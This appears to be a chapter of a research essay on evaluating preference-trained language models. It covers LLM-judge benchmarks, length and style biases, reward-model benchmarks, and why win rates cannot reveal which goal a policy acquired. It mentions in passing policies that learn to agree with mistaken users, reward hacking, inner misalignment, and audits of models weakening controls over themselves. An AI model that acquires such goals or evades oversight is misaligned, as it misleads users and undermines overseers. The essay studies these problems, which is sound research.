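In 2023, people strongly preferred chat models to the base models they were built from, yet the two scored almost the same on standard knowledge tests. To measure this difference, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. An LLM judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average of its 160 grades.

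AlpacaEval compares answers instead of grading them. As *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes, the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to 805 instructions. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, sees each pair of answers in random order and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that ties with the baseline scores 50%. The version that papers now report also corrects for answer length.

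Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To build the benchmark, Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) sorted 200,000 of these prompts into 4,000 topics. They had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring expertise, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics that scored well. For each of the 500 prompts, a judge model writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and marks its preference on a five-point scale. It repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, which makes 1,000 judgments per tested model. A Bradley-Terry model turns these into a win rate, and resampling the judgments gives a confidence interval.

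Li and colleagues compared the three benchmarks on 20 leading models of the time. In the table, separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Cost per model in 2024 | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | Grades each answer | $10 | 22.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 805 | Compares with GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | 83.2% |
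| Arena-Hard | 500 | Compares twice with GPT-4-0314 | $20 | 87.4% |

Benchmarks for reward models need no policy. Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model scores both answers, and its accuracy is the share of items where the chosen answer scores higher. Guessing would give 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by setting three rejected answers against each chosen one, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. It also adds questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between any two right answers, such as "red" and "green".

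### Cheap, comparable and easy to read

Suppose a reviewer receives two papers that each propose a variant of DPO. Both start from the same model, and one reports a win rate of 46% on AlpacaEval 2 while the other reports 41%. The prompts, baseline and judge are also the same, so the reviewer can compare the methods without looking at either paper's training data. If both papers reported goal tests instead, the reviewer would have to study each dataset, decide whether the authors had picked a plausible rival goal, and accept that the two tests measured different things. The authors would also have spent far more on testing, mostly on staff time.

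A small difference in win rates may not show which model is better. If the judge declared a win or a loss on each of 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 points either way. The interval for the difference between two such win rates would be about 5 points either way if their errors were independent, though in practice the errors partly cancel because both models answer the same prompts. Neither interval includes the variation between training seeds.

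Li and colleagues write that such a benchmark should separate models with confidence and agree with human preferences. These requirements are sensible for predicting which model people will like, but neither concerns the model's goal.

The benchmarks spread quickly. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) already described MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as the new chat evaluations and said they still needed much work. *RewardBench* and Arena-Hard followed in the first half of 2024.

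By late 2024 researchers were also using the scores to design methods. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) examined more than ten variants of DPO and remarked that each was claimed to outperform the original. They broke the variants down into seven components and looked for the ones that helped. For one component, the mathematical function at the centre of the loss, they kept DPO's version over a rival with weaker theoretical assumptions because DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. The method they assembled raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate from 22.92% to 51.66%. When researchers use the same benchmark to choose a method's parts and to report its success, the reported gain is likely to be somewhat too high. Anything the benchmark doesn't measure also has no influence on which parts they keep.

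Papers from 2026 still use these benchmarks, including those by Oi and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues graded earlier. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026), a paper on reward modeling, reports results on both versions of RewardBench. *FairJudge* (2026), which proposes a less biased LLM judge, credits MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena with establishing how researchers evaluate models by pairwise preference. These examples don't show how common the practice is.

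### A proof in favour of win rates

The best argument for win rates comes from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*. They begin with how preference data arise. A researcher picks prompts, two models (or the same model twice) answer each one, and a rater chooses the better answer. The researcher controls the prompts and the models, so only the rater's choices carry information from outside. An evaluation takes a new model, the prompts, the rater and a comparison model, or "anchor", and returns a number. Zhang and Ranganath call an evaluation *grounded* in the preference data if it meets two requirements:

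- Preference-consistency. If there is only one prompt and each model has only one possible answer, the evaluation must be higher when the rater is more likely to prefer the new model's answer.
- Prevalence-consistency. Every case must count in proportion to how often it occurs. If 80% of the prompts are about geography and 20% ask for poems, the overall result must be 80% of the geography result plus 20% of the poetry result. The same rule applies to the different answers that each model might give.

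They prove that an evaluation is grounded if and only if it has the form

average of h(P(y preferred to y₀ | x))

where the average runs over prompts x, the new model's answers y and the anchor's answers y₀, and h is any function that always increases. The reasoning is short. Prevalence-consistency splits any evaluation into cases with one prompt and one answer from each model, and preference-consistency fixes what the evaluation can be in each of those cases. Only the choice of h remains. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary win rate. A model whose answers have a 60% chance of winning on geography and a 90% chance on poems would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 66%.

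Other common measures don't meet the definition. Reward accuracy is measured on stored pairs of answers, and the trained model may almost never write anything like them. Average reward meets the definition only if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. So a reviewer who won't accept a falling training loss in place of a win rate is asking for information that the loss can't provide.

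The win rate is a good measure of how well a model satisfies certain raters on certain prompts. But two policies that give the same answers to those prompts get the same win rate for any choice of anchor and h. If one policy aims to say what is true and the other aims to agree with the user, no grounded evaluation can rank them on a sample in which no user is mistaken.

Adding prompts on which the policies differ helps only if the rater knows better than the users. The rater in the earlier example is wrong about 50 of 1,000 factual questions, so a truthful policy would have a win rate of 47.5% against one that copies the rater's beliefs. A different h would change the size of the gap but never its direction.

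Zhang and Ranganath don't deny this. They write that other notions of a good model rest on assumptions from outside the preference data, and an atlas that gives the capital of Australia is one such outside source. Their theorem is therefore a reason to report a win rate, but not to leave out a goal test. It even allows a win rate to serve as a goal test, since the researcher chooses the prompts. The prompts would have to be separating cases, and the judge would need the right answers.

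The theorem concerns the preferences of whichever raters the researcher cares about, so it also isn't specific to AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's judge, which is built on GPT-4 Turbo, is only a substitute for those raters.

### Length, style and wrong answers

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. But they also found several biases. When they showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, it gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases. They then took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. On ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Giving it a reference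 solution cut this to 3. Newer models have replaced these judges, so the figures are out of date, but they explain features of current benchmarks, such as Arena-Hard's practice of judging each pair of answers in both orders.

Length turned out to be the most troublesome bias. AlpacaEval's creators had left it uncorrected because people also tended to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues then showed how easily developers could exploit it. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed and compared these answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%.

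Their correction asks what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of equal length. It fits a regression to the judge's preferences:

P(tested model preferred) = logistic[model term + φ · tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction term]

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2, φ is 1, and the tested model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.76, and the judge prefers the tested model 64% of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to 45%, which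 means the tested model loses more often than it wins.

The length correction narrowed the gap in win rates between concise and detailed answers, to a range of 41.9% to 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the bias toward longer answers, perhaps unintentionally.

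Arena-Hard later added a similar correction that also covers headers, bold text and lists. Without the correction, asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With it, the same request lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. Corrections like these work well on a bias that someone has already named and measured, but they have no effect on biases they leave out, such as a preference for a confident tone.

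In *Style Outweighs Substance*, the published version of the critique *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in the Arena-Hard judge. They changed its instructions so that it rated each answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style as well as overall. They then compared how the models ranked on each criterion. Averaged over four judge models, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style drives the overall score, because the criteria overlap and a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also rate it highly on every criterion.

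Their second experiment is more convincing because it altered the answers directly. The researchers changed the best-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Reversing an important fact in every answer, for example by changing "always" to "never", lowered the score by 13%. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers in an irritating, sarcastic tone without changing their factual claims, the score fell by 96%. The two changes aren't equally large, since a single wrong fact may leave most of a long answer intact, while sarcasm affects every sentence. Even so, a policy trained for such a judge can raise its score far more by adopting a pleasant tone than by checking its facts.

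The same bias may explain how an 8-billion-parameter model can outrank GPT-4 on these benchmarks. Feuer and colleagues attribute one such result to the model's long, instructive and blandly polite answers to every prompt. They also found that scores from LLM judges correlated poorly with more objective tests. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.40 with HELM, a large collection of tests with known answers.

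As a remedy, they combined 19 existing benchmarks that have right answers and cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety. This keeps the judge's preferences out of the score but doesn't test what goal the model acquired. For example, they count one model as more honest than another if it does better on tests of world knowledge, though they admit that there is more to honesty. A policy that correctly names every capital city but still agrees with users who are wrong would score as very honest by this measure.

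More recent work has tested judges and reward models for such weaknesses. *JudgeBench* (2024) found that GPT-4o, judging with the Arena-Hard instructions, scored between 50.65% and 75.00% depending on the category, where guessing would score 50%. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model's scores respond to small changes in content and not to differences in style. These projects make scores more trustworthy as measures of quality, but they don't make them better evidence about a model's goals.

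### Objective mismatch

In 2023 Lambert and Calandra argued that a good reward model, a policy with high reward and a high win rate often don't go together, though reviewers might reasonably hope they would. Developers train the reward model to agree with labels, train the policy to score well with the reward model, and evaluate the policy with tests that played no part in either step. Nothing in the mathematics links these three objectives, and Lambert and Calandra called the resulting gap *objective mismatch*. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. Each stage of its training may have looked successful on its own measure. They noted that DPO merges the reward model with the policy, which removes one of the gaps but leaves the gap between training and evaluation.

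Their position paper argued for measuring these links, and others have since measured some of them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues designed a successor to RewardBench to predict performance better, and it did so for one use, selecting the best of several answers. They had a policy write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on the new benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

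Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, and reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided that the reward model and the policy came from the same model family and had trained on similar prompts. When these conditions weren't met, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. The researchers conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. A reviewer who accepts benchmark accuracy as evidence about the trained policy is therefore assuming a relationship that holds only under some conditions.

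Objective mismatch is a disagreement between measurements, and better measurements can reduce it. A wrongly acquired goal is a different problem. In CoinRun, the measurements all agreed during training, and the agent still didn't learn to pursue the coin.

### Two reviews of benchmarks

If researchers claim that a benchmark measures honesty, someone should check that it does. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test result supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark papers provide evidence of construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then coded each paper.

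Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers singled out alignment benchmarks, 8.1% of the total, as often targeting contested ideas such as harmlessness. These percentages are better read as rough estimates, because when the reviewers coded 46 papers twice, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.524.

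All 445 papers came from conference proceedings, so they had passed peer review. Nearly half gave no evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it measured, even though the benchmark was their main contribution. Reviewers are probably no stricter with a preference-learning paper that merely uses an established benchmark. But the study included no rejected papers, so it can't show whether evidence of validity improves a paper's chances of acceptance.

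*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) is a smaller audit that looked specifically at alignment. Two outside coders graded 16 benchmarks, including MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and RewardBench but not AlpacaEval. They gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight dimensions, such as whether it tests a model's handling of unclear requests or its memory of what a user said earlier. The coders' agreement was high (kappa = 0.87). None of the benchmarks tested whether a model helps users check its answers, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model works.

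The eight dimensions all concern how a model interacts with users. None covers which goal the model acquired, so a benchmark could get full marks on all eight without containing a separating case. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that another research tradition would have produced a different list. But adding "tests the acquired goal" as a ninth dimension would be awkward, because the coders would have to grade each pairing of a benchmark with a training set.

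In the audit, Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that only fixed tests of model outputs are scalable and comparable between laboratories. They agree that comparability is important but reply that current practice often puts it ahead of validity. A goal test puts validity ahead of comparability. It fits one method and one dataset closely, and a reviewer can't place its result on a leaderboard.

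### Do reviewers demand them?

The evidence so far covers what authors report and what conferences accept. It makes it plausible that reviewers ask for win rates, but authors might instead report them because they expect reviewers to ask, or because they copied the evaluation from a previous paper. Oi and colleagues' reuse of SimPO's settings fits all of these explanations, because copying settings saves work, allows comparison with earlier results and gives reviewers less to object to.

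Authors try to anticipate reviewers' objections. In their audit, Vishwarupe and colleagues answer what they call "a common reviewer intuition" about whether step-by-step reasoning counts as support for users. This is a single example, and it's unclear from the passage whether an actual reviewer had raised the point, but it illustrates how authors can write for an imagined reviewer. If enough authors do this, a benchmark can become effectively compulsory even if no one demands it.

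The habit may strengthen as conferences grow. Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025), in *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*, report that annual submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, grew from fewer than 500 in 2017 to over 11,600 in 2025, while the estimated number of reviewers rose from under 1,000 to more than 18,300. They argue that newer or less engaged reviewers now write a growing share of the reviews. Reviewers with little time or experience may find a familiar score easier to check than an unfamiliar experiment, but this is a guess, and the figures don't measure how reviewers behave. The reviewer estimate also assumes that each person writes three reviews, so it can't be used to tell whether individual workloads have grown.

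Researchers could use public reviews to test which explanation is right. ICLR publishes its reviews, the authors' replies and the final decisions on OpenReview, and Sun and colleagues count over 36,000 such records from 2017 to 2025, including those of rejected papers. Researchers could draw 300 submissions on preference learning and sort every request in their roughly 900 reviews into categories such as "another benchmark", "another baseline method" and "a test of behaviour in new situations". They could also record which evaluations were in the original submission and which the authors added later.

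If papers report win rates because reviewers ask for them, many reviews should request missing win rates, and authors should add them in response. If authors are anticipating reviewers or copying each other, submissions should already include win rates, and few reviews should mention them. Distinguishing anticipation from copying would take interviews or a survey, because both would look the same in submissions and reviews. Reviews that don't mention goal tests would also be hard to interpret, since a reviewer may think such a test unnecessary or may never have considered it.

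Reviews of papers that included a goal test would be the most informative, because they would show whether reviewers gave credit for the test, ignored it or complained that its result was inconclusive. A higher acceptance rate for these papers wouldn't prove that the test helped, since groups with the time to run one may also write better papers. A fairer comparison would be to randomly assign reviewers to read the same paper with or without the goal test.

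## How expertise is divided between reward and interpretability researchers

A research group with enough money, time and goodwill from reviewers may still have nobody who knows how to test the goals a model has acquired. Testing them requires three skills that researchers tend to learn in different places.

| Skill | What it involves | Where researchers usually learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Cleaning comparisons, setting the drift penalty, noticing when a policy exploits its reward model | Groups that develop preference-learning methods |
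| Separating cases | Finding goals that fit the same labels, writing matched prompts, checking the judge | Research on goal misgeneralisation and model evaluation |
| Reading internals | Comparing activations, fitting sparse autoencoders, altering activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted | Interpretability groups |

The last column is a judgement based on who publishes what, since no one seems to have surveyed what research groups teach. There are exceptions, such as Liu and colleagues, who used all three skills to map how training on one value affects others.

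Researchers can test a model's goal without reading its internals, by using cases where the candidate goals would lead to different answers. Reading the internals would only add evidence about how the model arrives at its answers. A shortage of interpretability expertise can therefore explain why papers lack evidence from internals, the strongest kind, but not why they lack the test cases. Neither reward nor interpretability researchers need such cases for their usual papers. A reward researcher can publish a higher win rate, and an interpretability researcher can publish an account of how an existing model does some task, without asking which goals are consistent with the comparisons used to train the model.

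### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the usual names for the two halves of the problem, outer alignment and inner alignment. The paper considers what happens when training produces a model that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective of its own, which it calls a mesa-optimizer. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the developers want, and inner alignment is the problem of making the model's own objective match the training objective.

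In preference learning, a flawed reward corresponds roughly to goal misspecification, and a policy that learns a different goal from the one rewarded corresponds roughly to goal misgeneralization. A reward researcher can try to improve the reward and assume that the policy will pursue it. An interpretability researcher can study what a finished model computes without asking whether its reward was right. Both simplifications are reasonable within a single paper, but a test of acquired goals requires both the preference comparisons, to work out which rival goals fit them, and the trained policy, to find out which of those goals it acquired.

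"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) concludes that if mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to prevent, developers have to solve both outer and inner alignment before they can be confident in highly capable systems. If mesa-optimizers are very unlikely, inner alignment is not a concern, and if developers can prevent them, doing so may be better than trying to align them. The paper describes its work as speculative and calls for research into when these problems occur.

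A policy can acquire the wrong goal without searching through plans, and the CoinRun result holds whether or not the agent was doing so. A reward researcher who doubts that an 8B chat model searches through plans could overlook this and conclude that inner alignment doesn't apply to it. The online glossary for *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* includes a broader term, "behavioral objective", for the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, so the behavioral objective is close to what an acquired-goal test measures.

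It is hard to know how much the distinction contributed to the split. Researchers introduced RLHF in 2017, two years before the paper, and the two kinds of work need such different tools that people might have specialized in one or the other anyway.

### Measuring the distance between the groups

No published study seems to count how often reward and interpretability researchers write papers together or cite each other. The nearest evidence is about the divide between research on AI safety, which emphasises control and catastrophic risk, and research on AI ethics, which emphasises fairness and present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected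 papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

The network included 1,233 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords and 1,003 whose papers matched only ethics keywords. If these authors had chosen each other at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a field. The actual share is well above that, but other results suggest a less complete separation. Another 2,328 authors, or 51% of the network, had papers that matched keywords from both fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but they also lay on 52.9% of such paths when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network.

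Roytburg and Miller treat alignment and interpretability as branches of safety, so they would probably count a paper by a reward researcher and an interpretability researcher as a collaboration within safety. Their study shows that researchers can measure such splits, but it includes no estimate of the split between reward and interpretability researchers.

A similar study of reward and interpretability research would have to sort papers by what the researchers did, not by keywords. For example, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) would match keywords for both groups, although the work involved neither training a policy nor interpreting a model's activations. Coders could instead assign a paper to the reward group if the researchers trained a reward model or policy on comparisons, and to the interpretability group if they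 read or altered activations. The coders would count the papers that did both, then compare the share of collaborations within each group with the share when the group labels are shuffled.

Citations could reveal whether ideas travel between groups whose members don't work together. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, developed a suitable method and applied it to 20,604 papers related to explainable AI. For two groups of papers, A and B, they calculate

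citation rate = citations from A to B / (papers in A × papers in B)

If there were 800 reward papers and 500 interpretability papers, there would be 400,000 possible citations from one group to the other, and 1,200 actual citations would be a rate of 0.3%. Cunningham and Greene predict the rate from how similar the two groups' texts are and how similarly they cite everyone else. If the predicted rate were 0.8%, the shortfall would suggest that researchers were overlooking relevant work. In explainable AI, Cunningham and Greene found such shortfalls between people who develop explanation methods and those who could apply them, including several computer vision groups.

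A large shortfall still wouldn't prove that the split causes goal tests to be rare. To look for a link, researchers could take the random sample of 300 preference-learning papers proposed earlier and record which ones have an author who had previously published on interpretability or goal misgeneralisation. Suppose 60 papers had such an author, and those papers included four of the six goal tests. A result at least that lopsided would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The link could still have another cause, since papers with more varied authors may also come from larger and richer groups.

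### Interpretability applied to reward models

Some researchers already combine the two subjects by studying the interpretability of reward models. *Sailing by the Stars*, the survey of reward models mentioned earlier, lists this first among five challenges for the field, because most reward models output a score without an explanation that a person could check. The other four are building more general reward models, preventing reward hacking, drawing rewards from real-world results and learning continually. The survey does not list finding out which goal the policy acquired among these challenges.

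An early attempt to explain the scores is Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*. They used a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 pairs of answers, which people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also used two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one from before training on this dataset and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo marked each conversation for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the score:

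score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (feature weight × 1 if the feature is present, 0 if not) + error

Training raised the weight of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, both in the intended direction. But the reward model still gave a higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of the pairs it had trained on. In 8% of pairs, the earlier reward model agreed with the human choice and the later one did not.

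Some of these failures may be labeling errors. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models also matched it, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did. The 26% amounts to about 42,000 pairs. Someone testing a policy could search them for separating cases, because in each pair the human label conflicts with at least one other standard.

A regression can find only the features that someone thought to include. Christian, Kirk and colleagues avoided this limit by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They tested ten open reward models, nine of them from the top 20 on the RewardBench leaderboard. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on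 Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

The team also compared the reward models with people, using a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Among roughly 7,500 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the visitors and 6,591st on average for the reward models. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of minority groups appear often in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so a reward model learns to give the names themselves lower scores. The visitors weren't a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

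### Where reward models get their values

A reward model's preference for "love" or "freedom" begins in pretraining, before anyone collects preference comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used word lists that psychologists had validated for two kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "capability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 versions of a question about the greatest thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. On 27 questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

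To find out whether the original language models had the same leanings, the researchers treated Llama as if it were a version of Gemma that reward training had altered. This uses the DPO equation from earlier, in which the change in an answer's log-probability acts as an implicit reward. But the raw change is misleading for rare tokens. If Gemma gives a meaningless fragment a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million, the difference in log-probability is 6.9, a huge implicit reward for something neither model would write. The researchers therefore weighted the difference by the average probability:

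score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability under Gemma and q is the probability under Llama. The fragment now scores about 0.000003, while a word with a probability of 10% under Gemma and 60% under Llama scores 0.63. To check this measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words related to authority. The measure recovered these words better than the alternatives they tried. They then compared 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and "freedom" scored higher than "love" in every pair.

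They also trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. From runs on a second dataset, the team estimate that mitigating the difference takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000, though their modified training loss may have preserved the original leanings.

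Skalse and colleagues proved that different rewards can fit the same comparisons, and these experiments are a practical example. A developer who chooses between Llama and Gemma to build a reward model on is also choosing between values, perhaps without knowing it. RewardBench is unlikely to reveal the difference, because reward models with similar scores on it can rank these values differently.

### From the reward model to the policy

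These three studies examine the reward model but don't test what goal the policy acquires. Christian, Thompson and colleagues write that the differences affect the behaviour of language models trained on these rewards, because training favours the highest-scoring answers. This is plausible, but they didn't train a policy to check it. The starting model may also have leanings, which the drift penalty would help to preserve. Christian, Kirk and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that it was unclear how the behaviour of reward models interacts with the starting model and the penalty during RLHF.

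Reward models are also easier to study than fine-tuned language models. When the 2025 team looked at which words fine-tuned language models were most likely to answer its question with, common words such as "The" and "A" ranked above the informative ones. A reward model gives a clearer ranking because it scores each word as a complete answer. DPO trains no separate reward model, so researchers can examine only the policy.

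An experiment could connect the two. A group would train policies, each starting from either Llama or Gemma, against either a Llama-based or a Gemma-based reward model. Both reward models would have learned from the same comparisons. The group would then test the policies on requests where independence and relationships conflict, such as whether to accept a promotion in another city or stay near family. If the advice varied with the reward model, the bias would have passed into the policy. If it varied with the starting model, removing the bias from the reward model would do little good. With five seeds for each of the four combinations, the experiment would need 20 training runs. Christian and colleagues have released the code and reward models from their 2026 study, so the group wouldn't have to train its own reward models.

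These studies also use little of the skill in the last row of the table. They explain reward models mostly by applying methods from statistics and psychology to the scores the models give to text, and most of the researchers behind the two later studies work in experimental psychology. According to the 2026 paper, mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is still needed to explain how reward models inherit values.

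### The case for auditing later

The present division of labour may be efficient. Specialists are quicker at their own work, and most new methods never become important enough to audit. Suppose researchers publish 100 variants of DPO and others adopt five. Testing all 100 at the $17,200 estimated earlier would cost $1.72 million. Auditing only those five would cost $172,000 if an outside team spent twice as much on each. This arrangement worked for CoinRun, where a different group exposed the agent's wrong goal three years after the game's release.

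But the saving depends on how people choose the five methods. If they choose by win rate, a later audit can expose a bad method among the five, but it will miss any method that taught the intended goal more reliably and was dropped because its win rate was two points lower. People could still choose that method if they tested what goals the models had learned before adopting any of the methods.

Auditing later also works only if the auditors can obtain the models, have a reason to examine them, and can get their results to people who will act on them. Access is uneven in open research. Revel and colleagues could measure the effect of training because OpenAssistant had released reward models from before and after it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that poor documentation of training data made it difficult to trace a behaviour to its cause. To test a model's goals, auditors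 need the final weights, the comparisons, the starting model to see what training changed, and the training code if they want to run a control. Intermediate versions also help. The 2026 study could show when the gap between Llama and Gemma stopped narrowing because the team had saved its reward models every 1,000 steps.

Auditors have less reason to examine the model from a typical method paper. Findings about popular models interest more readers, so it makes sense to choose reward models from the top of a leaderboard, as the 2025 team did. The 8B policy from a paper on a new DPO variant may have no users outside the group that trained it. If nobody audits that policy before the method spreads, the first audit may be of someone else's model, trained on other data with several methods at once. It will then be hard to tell which method produced a goal the auditors find.

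Results sometimes reach reward researchers. *Sailing by the Stars* cites Revel and colleagues when it recommends auditing the data used to train reward models. But that advice is about datasets, and someone still has to turn it into a change in how people train policies. By then the original group may have moved on to another project.

Large developers can meet these conditions more easily. They have every version of their own models and a commercial reason to find faults, and their auditors may work in the same building as the people who run the training. In Højmark and colleagues' study of o3, for example, the team included researchers at OpenAI, so its outside specialists from Apollo Research could test versions from the middle of reinforcement learning. A group with only the released product could not have run those tests.

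Outsiders rely on what the developer publishes, usually in a system card, a report on a model's testing released with the model. The 2026 technical report on Beam serves a similar purpose. Its audits of whether the model weakens controls over itself help readers decide how far to trust Beam, but a model could pass every such audit and still have learned from preference training to agree with mistaken users. Three details in a system card would help a reader judge whether an audit tested the results of preference training: which version of the model the auditors tested, whether they had seen the preference comparisons used in training, and what the training team changed afterwards.

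Even a thorough audit of a commercial model reveals little about any one training method. The model has usually gone through several stages of training, and the effects of an earlier stage can persist, as they did in Brown and Young's agents. To attribute a goal to one preference-learning method, the developer would have to repeat that stage with a different method and compare the resulting policies. The group that invented the method has often run that comparison already, because it needed a baseline for its win rate.

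## What conferences and journals could change

Researchers choose evaluations with a particular conference or journal in mind, so these venues could make tests of models' goals more common by changing what they ask for. Their written rules already allow such tests.

### The rules in 2026

ICLR told its 2026 reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper. It asked them to judge whether the paper supports its claims and contributes new knowledge. ICML asked reviewers to check whether the experiments test the paper's hypotheses, and to rate soundness separately from impact. NeurIPS counts new insight from evaluating existing methods as original work.

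NeurIPS also requires authors to complete a 16-item checklist and rejects papers that leave it out. In the first item, authors state whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results, including how far readers can expect the results to generalise. Authors may answer "no" to an item if they explain why. A paper that claims better alignment based on a win rate arguably fails the first item already. But the item is general, and authors who think a win rate measures alignment will answer "yes" in good faith.

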